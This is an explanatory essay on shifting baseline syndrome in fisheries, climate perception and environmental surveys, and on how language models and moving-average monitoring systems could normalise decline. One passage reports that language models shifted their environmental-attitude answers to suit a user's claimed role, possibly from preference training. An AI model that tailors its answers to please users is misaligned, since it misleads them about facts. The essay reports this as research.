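# Shifting baseline syndrome in AI systems trained on recent data

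## What a shifting baseline is and how an AI system could have one

A baseline is the past or ideal state against which someone judges the present. Shifting baseline syndrome is the lowering, over generations, of what people accept as the normal state of something that is declining. The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly named it in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995). He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of its own career as the baseline and measured later losses from there. By the time the next generation started work, the stocks were smaller, and those smaller stocks became the new baseline. In his account, each generation could see the decline during its own career, but no one still working remembered the whole decline.

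Pauly wrote the piece in a hurry because a journal editor needed to fill a page after another contributor failed to deliver. He recalled this in *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"* (2017), an interview by the ocean conservation group Oceana. The "anecdotes" of the title are old reports of large fish and big catches, which Pauly thought fisheries scientists dismissed too easily. Astronomers, by contrast, use eclipses recorded in Sumerian and Chinese documents. The complaint is somewhat weaker now because most modern stock assessments include historical catches or estimate how depleted a stock already was when good data began. Old stories about abundance can also be badly wrong.

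The landscape architect Ian McHarg had come near the idea in *Design With Nature* (1969), which compares the modern landscape with the one ancient people lived on. The psychologist Peter Kahn reached it through children. Kahn's term is environmental generational amnesia: people build their idea of normal nature from what surrounded them in childhood, as the University of Washington's *Environmental Generational Amnesia* puts it, so each generation starts from a poorer version. Kahn (2015), in *Environmental Amnesia*, traces the idea to a 1995 study of 72 Black children in inner-city Houston, two-thirds of whom said they knew about air and water pollution. Yet they did not think Houston had a problem with air pollution, Kahn said in an interview, Down To Earth's *Environmental amnesia is constricting our intellect*, although it was then the most polluted city in the United States. They had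 the concept and did not apply it to the air they had always breathed. (Interviews with one generation cannot show a shift between generations, so the study suggests the mechanism more than it proves it.)

Kahn and Pauly differ on how easily people can correct a shifted baseline. As Kahn reads Pauly, people can correct theirs when shown evidence such as records of old fish catches. Kahn (2026), in *Reflections on: The Importance of Children Interacting with Big Nature*, holds that a baseline formed in early childhood is deeper and harder to change, but grants that the supporting research is still modest.

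Researchers distinguish two forms of forgetting. In generational amnesia, young people don't know about past conditions because they never saw them and nobody told them. In personal amnesia, a person forgets how conditions used to be. For example, a farmer of seventy who grew up among noisy hedgerows may now believe they were always this quiet. Papworth and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, count a case as genuine only if the environment has really changed and people's perceptions differ in line with that change. An old fisherman's tales of bigger fish may just be nostalgia if nothing has changed. If the environment has declined but young and old people both describe the past correctly, the baseline hasn't shifted. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 case studies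 and judged the syndrome widespread among people.

The same two conditions apply to AI systems. The thing a system describes must have declined, and what the system treats as normal must then have declined too.

### How a language model gets its picture of the world

Developers train a large language model to predict and produce text using a large body of writing, called its training data. For each passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word that came next would have scored higher. After a vast number of repetitions, the model contains a statistical summary of what people wrote. When a user asks about a healthy river, the model's answer depends on how rivers appear in the training data, rather than on a definition that someone entered.

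Those data come from several sources. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists material from the public internet, from partners, and from users, human trainers and researchers. For its model Claude Sonnet 5.5, the AI company Anthropic (2026) also lists synthetic data, meaning text that other models generated.

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contain nothing, and it tends to move forward with each new model. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists cutoffs from August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 to January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. Retraining means training a model again, usually with newer data added or older data dropped, and it matters a great deal which of these the developer does. A forecasting system that keeps only the last twenty years of data, dropping the oldest year whenever it adds a new one, is very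 like Pauly's young scientist, who started with the fish stocks of the day. The comparison fits poorly for a model retrained on all the old text plus two more years of new text.

A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, so developers add a further stage of training, which OpenAI describes as aligning the model to human values and preferences. In one common method, preference training, people compare answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model to give the answers that raters or users prefer. Each comparison is a relative judgment, so a rater can pick the better of two poor answers without setting an absolute standard for what is good enough.

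### Where a system can hold an idea of normal

An AI system's baseline could come from its training data, which shape more than the facts it knows. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models the opening words "In [year] there" and checked whether the likelier next word was a past-tense verb such as "was" or a present or future one such as "will". The year at which the balance tips is the model's implicit present, and on average it fell within about ten months of the training cutoff. When told that it was some other year, the models stated the new year 94.6% of the time, but the tipping point in their verbs moved to match it in only 1.7% of cases. Verb tense is very different from fish stocks, but this somewhat resembles Kahn's account of childhood, because the models' sense of the present comes from early data and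 persists when they are told otherwise.

Long records can also mislead. Pauly told Oceana that the world catch statistics of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization have a "presentist bias", because the agency corrects for missing data in the present but not in the past. This makes early catches look smaller than they were and hides a steep decline, so a model trained on the statistics would learn that catches had changed little.

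Designers can also set an AI system's baseline directly, by choosing the period against which it compares the present. People already made this kind of choice in conservation before AI. In 2012 the UK's Joint Nature Conservation Committee used data from the previous ten years to set restoration goals for the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea. According to *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions*, that choice ignored two centuries of lost biodiversity. In the Oceana conversation, the environmental writer George Monbiot objected to 1970 as the reference year for North Sea stocks, because mechanized fishing had begun over a hundred years earlier. Pauly made the same objection to using the 1980s as a target for rebuilding US stocks, some of which had already collapsed by then. Pauly, whose own reconstruction of world catches starts in 1950,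 conceded that any such date "will always be an arbitrary decision".

A fixed baseline, such as the year 1970, is a reference state that doesn't change. If it is set too late, it hides everything that came before, but it still shows later losses. A moving baseline is repeatedly recalculated from recent data, so it may hide later losses too. A monitoring program uses whichever kind its designers chose, and a more accurate model inside the program doesn't correct that choice.

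A shifted baseline could also come from the people who rate the answers. If they have come to accept thin forests as ordinary, they will prefer answers that do the same, and preference training will push the model towards such answers. There is some evidence that models adjust their answers to suit the user. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) put questions from a long-running German survey of environmental attitudes to language models. With three of the models, they added a line in which the user claimed a role, such as chief financial officer. They plotted the answers on two scales from 0 to 10, one for emotional concern about the environment and one for ways of thinking about it, and measured how far each model moved from its usual position. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved by 1.93 points on average, Grok 4.1 by 1.63 and GPT-5.2 by 0.74. The experiment did not isolate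 the cause, but Kunkel and colleagues point to earlier work in which human judges tended to prefer answers that agreed with them, which would make preference training a likely explanation.

### Three ways to go wrong

An AI system might describe a depleted sea as normal for any of three reasons. First, its data or its comparison period may not reach back before the decline. Adding older records would fix this. Second, the system may have information about the past but not use it, just as the Houston children understood the idea of pollution but did not apply it to Houston. More records would change little in that case, and people would have to question the system or train it differently. Third, developers may have trained the system to satisfy people who accept the present. The model then contains a correct history but never gives it to users who are content with things as they are.

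Of these, a simple lack of data about the past is the least likely for language models. Their training text includes old books and studies of decline, so "trained on recent data" is a matter of proportion. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) examined three collections of web text that developers use for training, with crawls running from 2013 to as late as 2025. A page crawled in 2013 may contain text from any earlier century. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted years in the training text of OLMo 2, an open model with a cutoff in December 2023. In phrases of the form "In [year]", the most common year was 2008 in the main body of text and 2010 in a smaller, curated part. Both years are well before the cutoff but still very recent on the timescale of the Dogger Bank example.

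Thomas and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on each single year of text and tested it on the other years. Prediction got steadily worse as the gap between the years grew, and it worsened more when a model trained on earlier text was tested on later text than the other way round. Newer text seems to retain a fair amount of the older language, at least over a dozen years. However, how well a model predicts words is only weak evidence of what it would call a normal catch of cod. The mixture of text also keeps changing. In the two collections that run past the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the estimated share of AI-written text rises sharply from that date.

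Developers can choose a quite different mixture of training data. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, assembled 54 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of historical text and used it to train a model for which the early twentieth century is the present. The model still did reasonably well at understanding language.

There is better, though indirect, evidence that models know about the past but fail to use that knowledge. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that prompting leading models to write as if they lived in an earlier period did not produce convincing results. Even after fine-tuning, a further round of training on selected text, human readers could tell the output from genuine period writing. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on English-language settings from 1831 to 1930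 and found progress, but no model was fully persuasive. Models that work through a problem in steps before answering could typically detect the weakness of their own answers, so they had at least some of the knowledge needed to improve them but did not use it when writing. A model could fail in the same way when judging a fishery, though that is a different task from imitating Victorian writing.

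### The missing direct test

No published study appears to have tested directly whether successive AI models come to treat a poorer natural environment as normal. The closest is the German survey experiment by Kunkel and colleagues, which compared 31 models. Nineteen scored above the average German of 2024 on both emotional concern and environmental thinking, and four scored below on both. The models' answers did not vary systematically with release year, as they ought to if newer models were drifting towards accepting a poorer environment.

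This is only weak evidence against the worry. The survey covers whether people feel anxious or angry about the environment and whether they would accept a lower standard of living for its sake, but not what they think a healthy environment contains. A model can express alarm about the oceans and still treat their condition in 1990 as healthy. The models also differ in maker, size and later training, any of which could hide a small trend.

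In the same study, however, some models may have treated current carbon prices as the right ones. When the researchers asked what emitting a ton of carbon dioxide should cost, most models answered 50 to 200 euros, below the German Environment Agency's damage estimate of 300 euros. Eleven models gave figures up to 100 euros, roughly the range of actual European permit prices, which averaged about 73 euros in 2025. Kunkel and colleagues warn against reading much into these answers because models handle large numbers badly and the questions may have been unclear.

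A proper test would start from the Papworth conditions. It would take a species with a well-documented decline, ask models with successive training cutoffs what its normal abundance is, and check whether their answers decline along with the species. The models would have to differ only in the dates of their training text. The single-year models that Thomas and colleagues trained come close to that design. But at 411 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), they are probably too small to give sensible answers about cod, and their text spans little more than a decade, which is shorter than the careers of the scientists Pauly described.

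## Fishers, farmers and weather posts: the evidence in people

Researchers have tested people for shifting baselines far more often than they have tested AI systems. The usual method is to ask young and old people in one place about the same fish, plants or weather. In 2005 Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues published such a survey from Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over about 60 years. They asked 108 fishers from three generations which species and fishing sites had become depleted. Old fishers named five times as many species as young ones, and four times as many sites.

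The researchers also asked each fisher about the best day's fishing of their life. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large predatory fish, on their best days as young fishers had on theirs. Large fish had been plentiful within living memory, so a young fisher could have heard about them from an older relative or neighbor. Yet few young fishers realized that large species had ever been common or that sites near the shore had ever been productive, which fits generational amnesia.

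Old fishers would report better record catches than young ones even in an unchanged sea, because someone who has fished for fifty years has had many more chances of an exceptional day than someone who has fished for five. They may also exaggerate. But either effect is unlikely to explain a factor of 25, and there is other evidence that the fish declined. In *Study Reveals Impacts of Fisheries on Gulf of California Coastal Marine Ecosystems*, a news release from the US oceanographic institution Scripps, the researcher Gustavo Paredes said that Gulf groupers and other large predators were among the most important catches in the 1970s and had become rare by 2000. Fishing effort had risen dramatically in between, mostly through more gillnets.

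Other surveys in the region found the same difference between generations. *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* reports that older fishers tended to describe a greater relative decline since 1970 than younger fishers did. *An interdisciplinary approach to evaluate the status* reports that only fishers over 55 perceived a drastic decrease in the large groupers of Baja California.

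The clearest example comes from Arraial do Cabo in Brazil. In interviews for *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, 73% of the older beach seine fishers, who haul their nets in from the shore, recognized one species of shark as overexploited. Beginners believed that the shark was naturally rare there. If the older fishers were right, the beginners had mistaken a depleted sea for a normal one, which is more than simply not knowing about the shark.

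### Counting the studies

Soga and Gaston's review is the best guide to how common this is. It covers 73 case studies from 30 countries, with 77 separate measures of what people perceived. The studies' designs differed too much to average the effect sizes, as an ordinary meta-analysis would, so Soga and Gaston counted votes instead. Each measure counted as one vote for whichever age group held the higher baseline. If a measure combined several results, such as perceived changes in a dozen species, they assigned it a direction only when more than 70% of those results agreed, and otherwise classed it as unclear. They then calculated how probable such a lopsided count would be if each clear vote were equally likely to go either way.

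| What the study was about | Measures | Older people held higher baselines | Unclear or conflicting | Younger people held higher baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 42 | 24 | 11 | 7 |
| Depletion of natural resources, mainly fish | 23 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Environmental degradation | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss of biodiversity | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 77 | 55 | 13 | 9 |

Older people held the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 clear results, or 86%. Coin tosses would produce a count that high less than once in a thousand tries. The pattern is much stronger for depleted resources (22 of 23) than for climate (24 of 31). Including the unclear climate results lowers the climate figure to 24 of 42, or 57%.

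Soga and Gaston offer several reasons for the difference. Fish stocks have recently fallen a great deal, so young people have missed more. Most of the climate studies come from poorer countries, where a change in the weather can ruin people's crops, so people of any age may watch it closely. Publication bias may also contribute, because fisheries researchers have often set out to look for differences between generations, and studies that found none may have gone unpublished. If that happened often, the weaker climate figure may better reflect how common the syndrome is.

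A count of votes also doesn't show the size of the effect. In one Alaskan study, the share of people who perceived worse water quality and less available water was over 70% lower among younger generations than among older ones. In an Italian study, the youngest fishers named over 80% fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest. Other studies found almost no difference between ages, but a tiny difference counts as much as a huge one. The method also doesn't account for each study's sample size or whether the result was statistically significant.

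The people in these studies are also unusual, since 60 of the 77 measures came from fishers, farmers and others who live directly off natural resources. Researchers have studied policymakers and scientists far less, although Pauly's original complaint was about scientists. The studies averaged 2.0 on a five-point quality scale, and only half examined any other factor, such as gender, that might explain a difference between ages.

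More fundamentally, every study in the review questioned people at a single point in time. To show directly that a population's baseline has fallen, researchers would have to ask people of the same age the same questions several decades apart. With a single survey, they cannot tell a falling baseline from an ordinary pattern in which every generation knows less when young and catches up later.

Hanazaki, Herbst and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research*, reviewed 84 studies that compared what people of different ages knew about useful plants. They judged that 54% fitted the syndrome, because younger people knew less and somebody mentioned that local plants or other resources were declining. The evidence of decline was usually anecdotal. But as Hanazaki and colleagues point out, learning takes time, so older people might know more plants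 simply because they have had longer to learn them. A woman who can name ten medicinal plants at twenty may well name forty at sixty, even if the forest has lost some species by then.

### Nostalgia as a rival explanation

Older people might also be wrong about the past, as they seem to be when they believe that morality has declined. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey questions, put to 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019, about whether other people's morality had changed. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said it had declined. People in 59 other countries gave similar answers.

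Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked at survey questions about how the people around respondents behaved at the time. They found 107 that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart, with over 4.4 million American respondents between 1965 and 2020. If morality had been falling for decades, these reports should have grown worse, but they hardly changed. The year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in answers on average.

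The proposed explanation for the illusion has two parts. People hear more bad than good about strangers, which makes the present look bad. Bad memories also fade or soften faster than good ones, which makes the past look better than it was. If this is right, the illusion should weaken for people the respondents know well and for times they cannot remember. In further experiments, respondents indeed thought that the individuals they knew personally had become kinder and more honest over fifteen years. They also perceived no decline in the decades before their birth, and thought it began at about the time they were born.

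In one of these experiments, older respondents reported more moral decline than younger ones, just as older fishers report a greater loss of fish. But the older respondents were describing a longer period, and when Mastroianni and Gilbert divided the reported decline by the respondent's age, the yearly rate was the same for young and old. This is the most awkward result for environmental surveys, because it means that older people can report more decline than younger people even when nothing has declined.

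Older and younger people's reports can also differ when everyone is accurate. Suppose a fish stock falls by 2% a year and every fisher notices this correctly. Someone with forty years at sea has seen the stock fall by 55%, and someone with five years has seen it fall by about 10%. The younger fisher has a shifted baseline only if he takes the stock of five years ago as its natural state. Questions about what is normal or healthy are therefore better evidence than questions about how much has changed. Soga and Gaston included studies of both kinds, and they acknowledge that those asking about change are more indirect.

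Mastroianni and Gilbert also had to deal with a shifting baseline in their own method. If residents of Los Angeles called the traffic "heavy" in both 1942 and 2022, that wouldn't show that traffic had stayed the same, because their idea of "heavy" could have changed. Stable ratings of other people's morality might likewise hide a real decline. They reply that most of their questions were about specific acts, such as letting a stranger go ahead in a line, and those answers didn't change either. For the same reason, it is better to ask fishers how many groupers they caught than whether the sea is in good condition.

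Checking memories against records is the best way to rule out nostalgia, but most of the studies that Soga and Gaston reviewed lacked detailed records of past conditions. Soga and Gaston still doubt that false memories had much effect, because almost all the studies took place where the environment was deteriorating. The older people were therefore probably right about the direction of change, but they could have exaggerated its size.

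People's memories have sometimes matched the records when researchers compared the two. *Telling the same story* describes a Brazilian fishing village where fishers' accounts and records of landed catches both showed large, valuable fish such as bluefish and dusky grouper giving way to cheaper, more abundant species. The average position of the catch in the food chain, a common summary of landings, showed no decline. A monitoring program that relied on that number alone would have missed the change the fishers described.

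### A recovering river and an unexpected result

Most of this research concerns places that are getting worse. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025) covers one that got worse and then better: Qunli New Town, a recently built district of Harbin, in northeastern China, on the Songhua River. The river there had 79 fish species in the 1970s, 56 in 1990 and 34 in 2000. After the water became cleaner and the authorities restocked the river, the number rose to 64 by 2020. Over much the same period, an urban population replaced a rural one, so many of today's residents probably never saw the river as it used to be.

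A baseline can also hide a loss during a recovery. Someone who arrived in 2000 would see a river with 64 fish species as having nearly doubled its variety, though it still has 15 fewer species than in the 1970s. People can also make the opposite mistake and fail to notice an improvement, and Gao and colleagues suggest that they may then press less strongly for further restoration.

Gao and colleagues surveyed 1,018 people and compared their answers with official figures for natural habitat, water quality and fish species. In most cases, direct contact with nature did not bring an accurate understanding. People who took an interest in local nature or spent longer on each visit answered more accurately, while those who relied on television and other media tended to answer inaccurately. A survey cannot show whether these habits caused the differences in accuracy. Gao and colleagues also use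 "shifting baseline syndrome" more broadly than most researchers, to include false memories of the past. Papworth and colleagues treat a false memory as a reason to reject a case, so the two approaches would produce different counts.

The most direct evidence against the expected pattern comes from two rural communities in northeastern Brazil. Da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, compared a community beside a forest damaged by fire and logging with one beside a forest that a sugarcane company guards. They asked 210 residents whether each of ten native medicinal trees and shrubs had become more or less available since the resident's childhood or first contact with the plant. Perceptions were fairly similar across age groups, although the researchers had expected older people to report more pronounced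 changes, especially beside the damaged forest.

The young people in these communities may have learned from their elders. da Silva and colleagues mapped which age groups had learned or taught the medicinal uses of each plant, and these networks looked more resilient beside the guarded forest. The survey may also have been too coarse to detect a difference, because residents could answer only that a plant had increased, decreased or stayed the same. Someone who had seen half the trees disappear would have given the same answer as someone who had seen a tenth disappear. The result is a good reason to doubt that every damaged environment produces a shifted baseline, but it doesn't show that old and young people there remembered the same forest.

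### How quickly unusual weather becomes ordinary

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used Twitter posts to estimate how fast an individual's idea of normal changes, which surveys of different generations cannot measure. They assumed that people comment on weather when they find it unusual. If a temperature that once prompted many comments later prompts few, people have probably come to expect it.

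The researchers collected all 2.18 billion Twitter posts with a known location in the continental United States from March 2014 to November 2016, and counted those that contained weather words. For each county and each week of the year, they used the average temperature in 1981–1990 as a fixed baseline. A departure from that average is called a temperature anomaly. In a given week of the year, some counties had warmed a lot since then and others very little, so the researchers could compare places where the same anomaly had occurred many times with places where it was new. They adjusted for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users, the season and lasting differences between counties.

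People posted most about the weather when a cold week was unusually cold or a hot week unusually hot, but this effect wore off. In cold weeks, anomalies from two to eight years earlier reduced the number of comments on a new one. After more than five straight years of temperatures three degrees Celsius below the old average, such cold no longer drew extra comment. In hot and humid weeks, the effect seemed to fade even faster, although that estimate was less precise. When Moore and colleagues included hot places with drier air, the initial effect was smaller and the results became very uncertain.

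From the cold-weather results they built a formula for the temperature that people expect:

B(y) = w₂T(y−2) + w₃T(y−3) + … + w₈T(y−8)

Here B(y) is the baseline in year y, T(y−2) is the temperature two years earlier, and the weights w₂ to w₈ add up to one. Each weight depends on how strongly an anomaly from that many years ago reduced comment on a new one. Temperatures from two to four years earlier have the most weight.

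A baseline of this kind can hide a very large change. If the temperature rises by the same amount every year, the gap between the present and the baseline is that yearly rise multiplied by the average age of the memories in the formula. If the average age is four years and the climate warms by 0.05 degrees a year, the present is always 0.2 degrees warmer than people expect, even after a century, when the total warming has reached five degrees.

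Moore and colleagues applied their formula to 40 simulations of the US climate in this century under high greenhouse gas emissions. The warming became very large compared with the 1981–2010 average, but temperatures were only slightly higher than expected under the moving baseline, and in 26% of years they were lower than expected.

People might stop commenting on heat or cold because they have adapted to it, for example by buying better clothes or an air conditioner. To test this, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather, using two programs that score words as positive or negative. Unusual heat in humid places and unusual cold in cold weeks made posts more negative, and still did so after five to ten years of exposure, long after the extra comments had stopped. According to *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users*,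 earlier work on suicide rates and emergency department visits also found no adaptation to rising temperatures.

Five years is too short for one generation to replace another, so this resembles personal amnesia more than generational amnesia. It may not be forgetting at all, because someone who no longer posts about the heat may remember cooler summers and have nothing new to say. But Moore and colleagues found that, across counties, belief in climate change varied with recent temperatures relative to the moving baseline, even after they allowed for warming since the 1980s. That suggests the baseline affects what people think as well as what they post, but the researchers describe the result as preliminary. They also expect people to find it harder to get used to storms, floods and wildfires than to average temperatures.

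### Frozen lakes and rising curves

Even people who can see the whole record may underestimate a gradual change. Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, a series of experiments with 799 people. In the basic design, one group saw a chart of a fictional town's winter temperatures rising gradually over the years, while the other saw a chart showing only whether the town's lake had frozen each year. The researchers made the underlying trend equally strong in both charts.

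Those who saw the lake chart thought that climate change had affected the town more, by a modest but clear 0.4 standard deviations. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account, adds that this group also thought the temperature had risen more, even though it was the other group that saw the temperatures. The results were similar with real lakes and temperatures. According to PreventionWeb's *How clear and simple data visualizations bring climate crisis home*, a rising line can look gradual or unimportant, while a lake that stops freezing is a definite change of state.

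Neither group lacked information about the past, so a longer record would not have removed the difference between them. The form of the record mattered. A yes-or-no event such as freezing has the advantage of a fixed baseline, because water freezes at the same temperature however many mild winters people have lived through.

But the group that perceived more change was not necessarily more accurate, because the experiment compared two charts of equivalent trends and had no correct answer for how badly the town had suffered. A yes-or-no record can also fail to show a change for a long time. A lake in a very cold place may freeze every winter through several degrees of warming, and its chart would show no change until the winters were almost too warm for the lake to freeze.

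### From people's baselines to training text

Language models learn from text written by and about people, including fishers, farmers and Twitter users. If people's baselines have moved, some of that text will describe a depleted environment as normal, though this is an inference because none of these studies tested a model. For example, one of the beginners in Arraial do Cabo might write a local fishing guide that describes the shark as naturally rare. A model trained on that guide would learn a false statement about the past that the writer believed.

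The weather posts suggest that people with a shifted baseline may not write about the change. After several unusually hot summers, they post less about the heat. Their mood remains worse, but it shows in posts about other subjects, where a model would have little reason to connect it with the temperature. Later text would then contain fewer signs that the heat was unusual, even though it was still harming people. A model could get the temperatures from weather records, but it would have less evidence of how people experienced them.

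When an old fisher dies without telling anyone about the groupers, the knowledge is lost. If someone writes down what fishers remember, as Sáenz-Arroyo and others did in their surveys, a later model can still learn from it.

Text also preserves nostalgia. Mastroianni and Gilbert quote the Roman historian Livy complaining of his fellow citizens' moral decline more than 2,000 years ago. A model trained on centuries of such complaints could learn that people used to be kinder, while learning from recent writing about the sea that large fish were always rare.

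## Monitoring systems that compare the present with a moving past

A monitoring program's baseline can shift even if every old record survives and nobody forgets anything. Many programs compare each new measurement with a moving baseline, usually the average of recent years, and raise an alarm only when the difference is large. A slow decline may never set off such an alarm.

### Why the gap stops growing

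Suppose that a quantity falls by an amount d every year, and that a program compares each year's value with the mean of the previous n years. Last year's value was d higher than this year's, the value two years ago was 2d higher, and the oldest value in the average was nd higher. The gap between the baseline and the present is the mean of these differences:

gap = (d + 2d + … + nd)/n = d(n + 1)/2

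After the first n years, the gap depends only on the speed of the decline and the length of the average, so it stays the same however long the decline lasts.

Some programs use an exponentially weighted mean, in which older years count for less and less but never drop out entirely. Each year, the program moves the baseline a fraction a of the way towards the newest value. This shrinks the gap from g to (1 − a)g, and the next year's fall then adds d. The gap stops changing when g = (1 − a)g + d, which gives:

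gap = d/a

If a is 0.2, the gap settles at five years' worth of decline. In both formulas, the gap equals the yearly change multiplied by the average age of the data in the baseline. The same was true for the temperatures that Twitter users had come to expect.

Suppose a fish stock starts at 100 in year 0 and falls by 1 a year. A monitoring program compares each year's stock with the average of the previous ten years and sounds an alarm when the stock is at least 10 below that average. Those ten years are on average 5.5 years in the past, so the gap settles at 5.5, which is too small to trigger the alarm. The table compares this with a fixed baseline of 95.5, the average of the first ten years (0 to 9).

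| Year | Stock | Moving baseline | Gap from moving baseline | Gap from fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 95.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 15 | 85 | 90.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| 30 | 70 | 75.5 | 5.5 | 25.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 55.5 | 5.5 | 45.5 |

The alarm sounds in year 15 with the fixed baseline, but with the moving baseline it still hasn't sounded by year 50, when half the stock has gone. Even the fixed baseline is a little too low, because the stock was already falling during the ten years it covers.

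The moving-baseline alarm responds to the speed of a decline rather than its total size. Here the stock would have to fall by at least about 1.8 a year to set it off. An agency can miss a large total loss in the same way when it approves one small loss after another and compares each only with the state that the last one left. A sudden crash does set off the alarm, but only for a while. If the stock had held steady at 100, then dropped to 60 and stayed there, the alarm would sound for eight years and then stop, because eight of the ten years in the average would by then be years at 60.

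Whether and when the alarm sounds depends on the averaging period, the threshold and the pattern of decline. A 30-year average would give a gap of 15.5, which is large enough to trigger the alarm. If the program averaged every year since the start, the gap would keep growing at half the speed of the decline, and the alarm would sound in year 19. An alarm set to sound when the stock is 10% below its ten-year average would not sound until year 51, when the stock is down to 49. If the stock instead lost 1% of what remained each year, it would always be about 5.4% below the average and the alarm would never sound.

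### Why designers still choose recent data

Designers have good reason to prefer recent data, because predictions go out of date. To measure how quickly this happens, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, took 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices, trained four common types of model on one year of data at a time, and tested them on later data. In 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, the predictions got worse as the model aged, even though the researchers had deliberately picked datasets without abrupt changes. Some models lasted much better than others. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year and then began to fail, while a simpler model stayed accurate throughout.

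In medicine, the usual advice is to watch for such losses and retrain when they matter. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews the methods. Patients, treatments and the rules for diagnosis all change. In April 2020, for example, the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a model that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the model was giving false alerts. In simulations of such events, retrained models predicted sepsis better than unchanged ones.

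Predicting an outcome accurately is different from judging whether it is acceptable. Suppose a hospital's death rate rises slightly every year because its care is getting worse. A model retrained on last year's patients could predict this year's deaths very well, and its accuracy score would not reveal the decline in care. The model would be working as intended, but it would be a mistake to treat the number of deaths it predicts as acceptable.

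Retraining on recent data can also hide a decline in the model itself. In one method that Guan and colleagues describe, a hospital compares the model's current accuracy with its accuracy on a validation set, a sample kept aside for testing, and acts if accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen amount. The baseline is fixed as long as the validation score stays the same. If the hospital retrains the model every year and adopts each new score as the standard, the baseline is only a year old. A model that lost one percentage point of accuracy a year would then never exceed a two-point limit.

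However, hospitals have reasons unrelated to shifting baselines to keep their old records. Guan and colleagues cite a study of hospital records in which repeated updates could produce more false positives even while a common measure of accuracy looked stable. Retraining on the full history was more robust than updating with recent data alone. A model updated only on new cases may also lose what it had learned about rare diseases, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Anyone who later wants to look for a slow decline can use the same old records.

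### Forecasts that lose little by ignoring a trend

Including a slow trend does little to improve a short-range forecast. Da Silva and Bandeira (2026) show this in *Desertification Forecasting in Semi-Arid Regions*, using satellite data from Ceará, a dry state in northeastern Brazil. They divided the state into cells about 2.2 kilometers across and gave each one a yearly degradation score from 0 to 1, based on how much pasture or bare ground it contained. Between 2000 and 2023 the state's average rose from 0.238 to 0.350, or about 0.005 a year.

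Single cells changed much less smoothly. In a typical year more than half didn't change at all, while others jumped up or down. The standard deviation of the yearly change was 0.053, over ten times the average rise. Some jumps came from real changes in land use and others from errors in the maps, such as natural vegetation that the mapping software had classed as pasture.

Da Silva and Bandeira then used the 2017 map to forecast each of the next six years. The simplest method, persistence, assumes that every cell will stay the same. The others add some form of the trend from 2000 to 2017. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives more weight to large errors.

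| Forecast | One year ahead | Three years ahead | Six years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.0513 | 0.0954 | 0.1453 |
| Add the state's average yearly rise | 0.0514 | 0.0952 | 0.1413 |
| Add the average rise for cells with a similar score | 0.0514 | 0.0946 | 0.1389 |
| Extend each cell's own trend | 0.0536 | 0.1042 | 0.1589 |

Adding the known trend did not improve the one-year forecast, but it reduced the error at six years by about 3%, or by 4.4% when the rise depended on the cell's score. This is because the squared error is the sum of the squared random scatter and the squared bias (the average error in one direction). One year ahead, the scatter contributes about 0.053², or 0.0028, and the missing trend contributes 0.005², or 0.000025. Ignoring the trend therefore makes the typical error only about 0.4% larger, and a small mistake in estimating the trend can cancel the benefit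 of including it.

The bias accumulates, though. After six years, the no-change forecast put the state's average score 0.033 too low, missing the entire rise. This bias still accounted for only about 5% of the squared error, because the jumps in single cells were so large. A developer who chose between models by their one-year error would have no reason to prefer one that included the trend, even if the state government most needed to know about the trend.

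The researchers also built a neural network that starts from the no-change forecast and learns what to add to it. In the south of the state, its error was 1.6% lower than that of the no-change forecast one year ahead and 4.4% lower four years ahead. But it reproduced only 53% to 69% of the rise in the average. They had trained it on the north, where land was degrading more slowly. For 2030, it forecasts a state score that implies a rise at about half the recent rate, and Da Silva and Bandeira think this forecast is more likely to be too low than too high.

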